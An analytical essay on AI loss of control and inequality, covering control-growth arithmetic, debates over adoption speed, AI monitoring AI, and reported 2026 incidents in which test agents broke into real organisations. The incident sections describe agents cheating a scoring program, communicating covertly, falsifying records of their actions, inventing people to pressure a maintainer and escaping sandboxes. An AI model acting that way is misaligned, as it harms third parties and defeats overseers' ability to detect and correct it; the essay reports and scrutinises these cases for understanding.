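A test result describes one model, so if a full examination takes six months and the developer releases a new model every three, the examiners will report on a model that is already two generations old. Recent releases have been nearly that frequent, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed Claude Opus 4.5 within about three months. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to study how much AI had sped up the company's research.

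Tests also take longer to build as models improve. METR has to time skilled people on its tasks, so each attempt at a week-long task takes a professional a week. Six months passed between its warning about the old tests and the publication of harder ones, long enough for a horizon that doubles every four months to grow almost threefold. Some research can't be sped up at all, such as a study of whether people grow careless after using an agent for a year.

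However, slow testing weakens control only if the developer doesn't wait for the results. Drug companies normally can't sell a new medicine until the trials are over, so the trials set the pace. An AI developer could also wait, or a law could require it to. Test results also carry over in part from one model to the next, depending on how much the developer has changed. The lag between tests and models is therefore much easier to remove than the limits of human reaction time, at least technically. It persists because waiting costs money and lets competitors catch up.

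### The arithmetic of required and available control

All three mechanisms describe a race between the control needed for people to keep directing AI systems and the control that people can supply. The numbers below illustrate how the argument works and are not meant to describe the real world.

Suppose required control starts at 1 and doubles every 4 months. Available control starts at 4, so people have more than enough at first. The table shows three ways available control might then grow.

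| Month | Required control | Available, doubling every 12 months | Available, doubling every 4 months | Available, adding 4 each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 52 |
| 24 | 64 | 16 | 256 | 100 |
| 36 | 512 | 32 | 2,048 | 148 |

If available control doubles every 12 months, required control catches up with it after a year, and a year later people can supply only a quarter of the control they need. If available control doubles every 4 months, people always have four times as much as they need. If it grows by a fixed amount each month, required control catches up after about 27 months. A larger fixed amount would delay this but not prevent it, because exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth.

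When both quantities grow exponentially, and required control grows faster, a short formula gives the time until they meet:

time = log₂(starting ratio) ÷ (1/doubling time of required control − 1/doubling time of available control)

In the example, this is 2 ÷ (1/4 − 1/12), or 12 months. A larger head start helps little. If available control started at 8 instead of 4, people would gain only six months, whereas they would gain twelve if it still started at 4 but doubled every 6 months instead of every 12.

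The argument that control eventually fails therefore depends on required control growing faster than the means of control, which exponential growth in capability doesn't establish. Wiener recognised this in 1960 when he wrote that our understanding of machines should develop "pari passu", or in step, with their performance. METR's time horizons don't measure the means of control, and they are only a loose guide to required control, which needn't double whenever capability does. Perhaps each doubling of capability calls for one more safeguard of the same size. Required control would then rise in a straight line while capability grew exponentially, and modest but steady growth in the means of control could keep up.

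### Does risk grow faster than technology?

Alexey Turchin, who writes on threats to human survival, holds that when technology grows exponentially, the probability of a global catastrophe grows even faster. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) supports this with a model that covers both engineered viruses and AI whose goals conflict with human ones.

They start with a fixed number of groups, *n*, that have some dangerous technology. Each group has the same small probability, *p*, of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that the world avoids catastrophe for *T* years is then (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). With 100 groups and a *p* of one in 100,000, the risk of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent after about a century and 95 per cent after about 3,000 years.

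Shovelain and Turchin next assume that the number of groups grows exponentially because technology gets cheaper. By their figures for the distribution of wealth in America, halving a device's price triples the number of people who can buy it. In their worked example, the probability of catastrophe rises from 1.4 per cent in year 10 to 98.7 per cent in year 20. They call such a period a "dangerous decade" and think it could begin as early as the 2020s. When they also assume that the technology itself becomes more dangerous, the probability rises from 2 per cent to near certainty in under a year.

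The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains its authors' queries to each other, and its worked example has two mistakes. It applies the current number of groups to every past year, as if all the groups in year 20 had existed from the start. Correcting this alone, by adding up the risk year by year, gives a probability of about 43 per cent by year 20. The paper also describes the number of groups as doubling every two years, but its formula multiplies the number by 2.72. With both mistakes corrected, the probability is only about 3 per cent in year 20 and doesn't pass 98 per cent until year 34. The curve keeps its general shape, staying low for a long time and then rising steeply, but the rise from 1 to 99 per cent takes about 18 years.

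This version of the model also does not show risk growing faster than technology. As long as the probability of catastrophe is small, it grows at the same rate as the number of groups. It grows faster than technology only if each group also becomes more dangerous. Shovelain and Turchin represent that increasing danger with a function that already grows much faster than an exponential, so they have largely assumed their conclusion.

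The biggest gap in the equations is that they leave out better defences. Suppose the 100 groups double in number every two years, while better safeguards halve the risk from each group over the same period. The total risk then stays at 0.1 per cent a year, which adds up to about 10 per cent over a century but is not concentrated in one dangerous decade. If safeguards halve the risk from each group every year instead, the total risk over all future years is only about a third of 1 per cent. Shovelain and Turchin propose a global system that would license a limited number of groups and enforce safety rules, but they don't model its effect.

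The model also suits engineered viruses better than frontier AI, which only a handful of companies can build. As evidence that the number of dangerous groups is rising, the authors cite enrolment in machine-learning courses, which they say has grown about tenfold a year since 2015. Very few of those students could train a frontier model, though models that anyone can download do give many more people access to recent capabilities.

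### The case that there is time to adapt

The best-known objection to this argument comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of applications and from their adoption, as the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains in announcing a talk by Narayanan. Methods may improve very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks arise mainly when people use AI, which happens slowly. In the illustration above, required control would then grow at the pace of adoption, and people would have decades to increase their supply of control.

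The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence before disputing it. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this caution largely to safety. One widely known tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. They also note that although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion had to wait until the cars were safe enough.

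The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance very quickly, replies that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted, whatever the official policies of hospitals and courts. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures show that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, but they don't measure how much people rely on it, since a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion can still ignore the answer.

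The group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that self-driving cars were slow to develop because AI needs far more data than people do, and that this could change. The comparison is a little unfair, since teenagers already have years of experience of the physical world. Even if its cars learned quickly, a company would still have to show that they were safe.

The group's best point is that slow adoption elsewhere would be little protection if a model escaped control inside a frontier developer. No hospital board or medical regulator stands between a new model and the company that built it, and the company's staff are exceptionally good at using AI. They have adopted it quickly, as Anthropic's figures for code written by Claude suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the role of AI in AI research to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project also expects growth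 without sudden jumps, but thinks it will become extremely fast within two to ten years.

Slow early adoption can't settle this disagreement, because an exponential curve also looks flat at the start. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly allows that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the core of their thesis is an account of how AI and society affect each other, not a particular prediction about impacts. That makes the thesis harder to refute, but someone could also accept it and still doubt that there are decades to spare. The objection is persuasive for medicine, courts and most ordinary businesses, but much weaker for the companies where a loss of control would be most likely to start.

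### Can AI help supervise AI?

If AI can do some of the supervising, available control might grow as fast as required control. Simple software already supervises other software, as the trading pause did in 2010, but it can catch only dangers that somebody has described in advance. A language model can look for a much wider range of problems and read code as fast as another model writes it.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested such an arrangement in 2023. They told GPT-4 to hide flaws in the code it wrote, had the weaker but more trusted GPT-3.5 look for suspicious passages, and allowed people to do a small amount of checking. This worked substantially better than simpler precautions. The test showed that a weaker model can help monitor a stronger one, but it covered only short programming problems and two models with a small gap in ability. OpenAI's agents have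 also had encouraging success at monitoring training runs, but that is a technical job with fairly clear signs of failure. Current models do much worse on tasks that call for judgment, and an overseer has to judge whether an unfamiliar action is harmful. A supervising model may also share the blind spots of the model it watches, especially if the same company trained both using the same methods.

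People would remain the slowest part of the system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI advisers will help considerably, but that the speed of human thought and institutional timetables will still limit how quickly good decisions can be made. Suppose AI could do 90 per cent of the work of oversight instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. Oversight would become ten times as fast, and no improvement in the AI could make it any faster. If the need for oversight doubled every four months, it would use up that tenfold gain in a little over 13 months. After that, people could keep up only by slowing the machines down or handing over part of their remaining work to AI.

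## Have people already lost control of AI systems?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Most of the break-ins happened while developers were testing how well the agents could hack. Developers run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. They usually do so without the filters that would stop a customer's agent from hacking, so everyone else's safety depends mainly on keeping the agent away from computers outside the test.

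The known damage was small. But control includes the ability to notice when a system does something it shouldn't, and people took between a few days and about three months to notice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

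The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Most of the agents soon got the right answer illegitimately. Their messages show that they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents did not need these clues.

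From 11 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for the company's internal messaging service. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. An internal research model carried out most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

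OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents began leaving each other messages during training on 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what these signs meant. Their repair happened to wipe the messages, and they let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

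METR's account is only partly independent. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says the report discloses every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the story of the missed signs comes from the company itself. That story is still fairly credible, because OpenAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

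### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment had left it online. The models treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise.

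In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into the third organisation after scanning roughly 9,000 targets. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found all three within two days of starting its review in July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

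The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its written reasoning in all four runs that the targets were real, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but each model faced a different situation, so the comparison is weak evidence.

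An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal that publishes health statistics. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test, although it too lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from government emails. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into the portal and read parts of its non-public program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor".

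OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in caused more anger than the damage did. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency took the portal offline five days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also ordered an inquiry into why the government's own systems had detected nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an October hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

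### Ten runs in 122

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, gave agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It turned off the developers' filters and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Staff discovered the activity after a security alarm on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, and Scientific American notes that no agent broke out of the test environment.

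| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The models overstepped in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but the rate varied widely between them. Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models never overstepped, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, since they had only about nine runs each. A model that oversteps in one run out of ten would have an almost 40 per cent chance of completing nine runs without doing so.

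The ten runs were not independent either. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them, so one bad run made others more likely.

The 8 per cent does not apply to ordinary use either. Most people never ask an agent to break into anything, and they use models with the filters on. After the July attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. If the same factor applied to AISI's test, about one run in 1,200 would go wrong, but nobody knows whether it would, since the tests and models differ. Even at that rate, a million runs would produce about 800 incidents.

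The rate also depends on what the testers count. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are one in 23,500, a rate almost 2,000 times lower than AISI's. But Anthropic counted successful break-ins at real organisations, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts and had given every agent open access to the internet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI's test shows that current models can behave this way for days without anyone telling them to.

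### Incidents in the autumn

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which AI agents from leading companies escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users did not want. More followed in October and November.

One incident grew out of an experiment on persistence. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, which runs the collection of problems the task referred to. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report based on coverage by BleepingComputer, the agents sent 36,411 requests in three hours to a decoy Epoch had set up. When the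 researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some of the agents went back to the original. Trajectory Labs says it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

This is poor evidence of how agents usually behave, because the instructions were designed to provoke them. It does support the view that impossible tasks are one reason agents overstep. OpenAI blames such tasks for much of what happened in July, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible. But impossible tasks can't be the only cause, since some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

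In another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI is unsure why the agent wrote them.

People have also started to suspect AI where there is no sign of it. After failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations: a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft, a software bug at the bank and a router installation at the regulator.

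### Early signs or badly run tests?

On one reading, these incidents are early signs that control is falling behind capability, which is premise 2 of the warning. The clearest example is AISI, which had let agents use the internet in such tests because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's repair in early July lasted three days because the people who made it did not understand what they were repairing. Verma (2026) argues more generally in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

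Some of the agents' behaviour in July would have made detection even harder. METR found that agents researched ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contain false entries. These were all small trials. Greenblatt says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans rather than the scoring program, but a false record misleads a human investigator whichever of the two it was meant to deceive.

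The other reading is that people configured and secured their tests badly, then found the problems and fixed them. Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, the match between what a model does and what people intend. The company saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI says that monitoring it already used elsewhere was not running on the July tests, and that its system as of late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had spent weeks studying the incident, and METR did not check the claim.

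This second reading is right about the configuration but too generous about people stopping the agents.

| Incident | Start to discovery by the operator | What ended it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | Many runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish; OpenAI began stopping the rest on 19 July | OpenAI quarantined the main model, extended its monitoring and paused some training |
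| Anthropic's tests | Up to about three months | One model stopped by itself; the code library's security system removed the malicious software | Anthropic halted its hacking tests and notified the organisations |
| Medicare portal | Up to about eight weeks | Nobody intervened | Australia took the portal offline and set up a task force |
| AISI's test | Three days | Staff ended all runs | AISI is restricting internet access and adding live monitoring |

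Only AISI's staff ended an entire episode themselves soon after an alarm. OpenAI's staff intervened after most of the attack on Hugging Face was over, and the other break-ins were discovered long after they happened.

A configuration fault can also be a sign that precautions have lagged behind capability. An open internet connection was fairly harmless when agents were too weak to break into a company through it, but it became dangerous as they improved, even if nobody changed the settings. The incidents therefore support the claim that precautions were behind capability in the summer of 2026. They don't show that precautions must stay behind, since most of the remedies were ordinary measures the organisations could have adopted earlier. The number of known incidents doesn't show whether the gap is still growing, because developers began searching old records in July, which would have raised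 the count even if agents had not changed. The number of incidents per million tasks, measured the same way each year, would be a useful figure, but nobody has published one.

### Local and general loss

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control that would be extremely hard or impossible to reverse. The report, as quoted by ASIS International, said such a loss becomes more likely if systems have goals that conflict with those of developers, users or society. It also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, so tests might miss dangerous abilities. Anthropic's models, by contrast, mistook real companies for a test.

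The summer's incidents came months after the report, but they don't contradict its judgment. People recovered by ending runs, cancelling login details and taking a website offline. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing old records as part of the clean-up, which it could afford. In August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the evidence as concerning separate abilities, not a proven capacity to cause a full loss of control.

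The computer scientist Stuart Russell nevertheless says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and cites the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. His disagreement with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is partly about definitions. A United Nations scientific panel, which reported in September, uses the term "loss of control" whenever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if only temporarily. By that standard, OpenAI lost control locally and temporarily in July, when its agents were attacking two companies without its knowledge and its first repair had failed.

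People could lose control of AI systems generally if agents kept running on other people's machines after their developer ended the test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet in this way. His forecast goes far beyond what has happened in the incidents so far. In July the agents reached machines at two companies, and Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere.

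A general loss of control might also happen without AI systems taking control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control. The disruption a faulty agent can cause depends on the work people have given it. OpenAI could end its July tests by accepting some delay to research, but a bank whose payments depended on agents could not switch them off without disrupting those payments.

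## Is inequality rising, and is AI a cause?

Premise 4 of the warning concerns economic inequality. Inequality is certainly high, but whether it is rising depends on the measure, because some kinds have grown for decades while others have shrunk.

### Income and wealth

Income is what a person receives over a period, such as wages, rent or interest. Wealth is what a person owns at one moment, such as a house, shares or savings, minus debts. Wealth is more unequal than income because many people earn a decent wage but own almost nothing. Economists measure inequality in both using top shares, the portion that goes to the richest 10 or 1 per cent. They also use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

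The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of companies, machines, buildings and land. A falling labour share usually makes incomes more unequal, because a small group owns most of the capital.

Inequality among all the people in the world depends on the gaps within countries and the gaps between them. If poor countries grow quickly, the world as a whole can become more equal even while inequality rises within most countries.

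The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* has the most detailed current figures. The richest tenth of people receive more than half of the world's income and own three-quarters of its wealth. The poorest half receive less than a tenth of the income and own 2 per cent of the wealth. Fewer than 60,000 people, the richest 0.001 per cent, own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. The numbers for the very rich are estimates, since most governments don't keep a record of who owns what.

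Guterres said that the richest 1 per cent hold 43 per cent of global financial assets, but the text of his speech, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's General Assembly Remarks on Priorities for 2026* (2026), gives no source. Oxfam, a charity, published the same figure in its January 2024 report "Inequality Inc.", using data from Wealth X, a firm that tracks very rich people. Guterres probably took it from there, directly or indirectly, so it was already old when he used it. It also leaves out houses and land, which are most of what middle-class families own. The richest 1 per cent therefore have a smaller share of all wealth, about 37 per cent according to StudyIQ's *World Inequality Report 2026*, a summary for exam candidates. Neither figure shows whether the share is growing.

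### Which measures have risen

| Measure | Direction |
|---|---|
| Share of world wealth owned by the richest 0.001 per cent | Up, from almost 4 per cent in 1995 to over 6 per cent |
| Income inequality among all the world's people | Down since about 2000 |
| Income inequality within countries | Mixed |
| Labour share of world income | Down slightly, from about 54 per cent in 2004 to about 52 per cent in 2024 |
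| Women's share of the world's labour income | Flat since 1990, at just over a quarter |

The economist Branko Milanovic estimates that the global Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, fell from about 0.7 at the turn of the century to about 0.6 in 2018, mainly because incomes in China, and later India, grew much faster than incomes in rich countries. He doubts that this can continue in the same way. China is no longer poor by world standards, so further growth there does less to reduce global inequality and may start to increase it.

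Inequality within countries follows no single trend. In the United States, most of the increase in income inequality came between 1980 and the early 2010s. In Latin America, the World Inequality Lab credits redistributive policies introduced after the 1990s with large progress in reducing inequality, though the region remains one of the most unequal in the world. According to the International Labour Organization's figures, more than a third of the decline in the labour share occurred during the pandemic years.

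The clearest increase is at the very top of the wealth distribution. Since the 1990s the fortunes of billionaires and people with over 100 million have grown by about 8 per cent a year, nearly twice as fast as the wealth of the poorest half. At that rate a fortune doubles every nine years. The share of wealth at the top changes much more slowly, because everyone else's wealth is growing too. At the pace of the past 30 years, the richest 0.001 per cent would take about 50 years to double their share.

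### How AI could raise the capital share

A delivery company with one driver for each van gains little by buying more vans, because they would sit idle without drivers. The extra vans make drivers more valuable and vans less valuable. If the vans could drive themselves, the company could keep adding them, and a growing share of its income would go to whoever owned them. Economists express the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. It is below 1 if the two mostly have to be used together and above 1 if one readily replaces the other.

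In a standard model, with *K* for the amount of capital and *L* for the amount of labour:

capital share ÷ labour share = constant × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose the capital share is 40 per cent, so the ratio on the left is 40/60, or about 0.67, and capital per worker then quadruples. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half and the ratio doubles to 1.33, so the capital share rises to about 57 per cent. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to a quarter, so the capital share drops to about 14 per cent.

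| σ | New capital share | Change in wages | Change in total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | +104% | −49% |
| 1 | 40% | +74% | +74% |
| 2 | 57% | +40% | +180% |

Wages in this model rise in every row, even when machines replace people fairly easily, though in that case workers fall far behind the owners of capital. When σ is 0.5, accumulating capital leaves the owners worse off, because they have four times as much capital but their total income from it halves.

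The model assumes that technology stays the same while capital accumulates, but AI might also change the technology. If a company hands a task from its staff to software, the capital share can rise even if σ is below 1. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who study automation this way, add that workers have historically regained their share of income by taking up new tasks that machines could not yet do.

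### Capital in the 22nd Century

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses this model to argue that advanced AI would make inequality extreme. The title alludes to Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-first Century*. Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process.

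Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. His theory needs σ above 1, and most evidence puts it below. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the American economy. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, as one would expect if labour limited production. Capital accumulation therefore corrected itself by lowering returns and raising wages.

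Trammell and Patel expect this correction to fail once robots and AI can do every kind of work, or produce a close substitute for it. Extra machines would then no longer need extra people, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 per cent. The effect on people's incomes would depend on who owns the capital. They put the Gini coefficient in the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, typically an ordinary house, which would gain little from automation. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might therefore reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa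 in 2014.

Inequality could then keep growing, because large investors can get better investments. The part of American corporate capital held by private firms, whose shares the public can't buy, rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. New entrepreneurs now break up old fortunes to some extent, but this would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody owned.

The essay doesn't predict when any of this will happen, but it cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when machines would be able to fully automate all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 per cent chance by 2058. Those answers are old for such a fast-moving field, but they show that the argument concerns an economy that may be decades away.

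In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may make it easier to substitute capital for labour and that the capital share of income may rise, but he disputes that it would therefore reach 100 per cent. That would require either that people have no comparative advantage in any task or that capital grows faster than labour for ever. For capital to keep growing faster, the return on new capital must stay above the interest that savers demand, perhaps 3 per cent a year, plus depreciation, however much capital already exists. Rapid progress increases depreciation, because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value every year, its return must stay above 33 per cent indefinitely. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 per cent.

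Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel skip over this middle ground. But his 30 per cent fits the most advanced chips better than power stations and factory buildings, which last for decades. The two sides disagree less about inequality than the titles suggest. Because so few people own most shares, a capital share of 70 per cent would be enough to make incomes far more unequal than they are in any rich country today.

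Other critics question whether the model's assumptions would hold. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but asks why humans would still own the capital if AI systems outperformed them at everything and multiplied without limit. People would then face a loss of control first, and the division of wealth among them would be a lesser problem. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* replies to a similar essay by another blogger, who expects AI to freeze the distribution of wealth because everyone will have equally good AI advisers and earn the same return. The reply argues that governments would be fairly likely to step in, because voters who oppose wealth taxes today might change their minds if the alternative were permanent rule by immortal, unemployed plutocrats.

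### Young workers and new graduates

If AI is already replacing labour, the effect should appear in employment before national income. The most discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

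Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier, the gap on the same measure was 15 per cent. Earlier versions of the paper reported gaps of 13 and then 16 per cent, but they calculated them differently, so comparing those figures with the 19 per cent exaggerates the trend.

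Several details suggest that AI is at least partly responsible. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. One explanation is that language models learn from written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, while older staff know things nobody has written down.

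The study is also evidence against a general loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown AI to be the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

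Graduates have had a hard time by other measures too. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7 per cent in June, against 4.1 per cent for all workers. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign that graduate unemployment had jumped as AI spread. They used the US government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026, which they think may be the first with enough AI in workplaces to detect an effect. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* reports that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 averaged 7.3 per cent from June to August. The averages for earlier summers since 2022 ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 per cent, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't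 being hit by AI effect*. Unemployment among these graduates also hadn't risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. Graduate unemployment also varies by more than a percentage point from one summer to another, so the survey could miss an increase of half a point.

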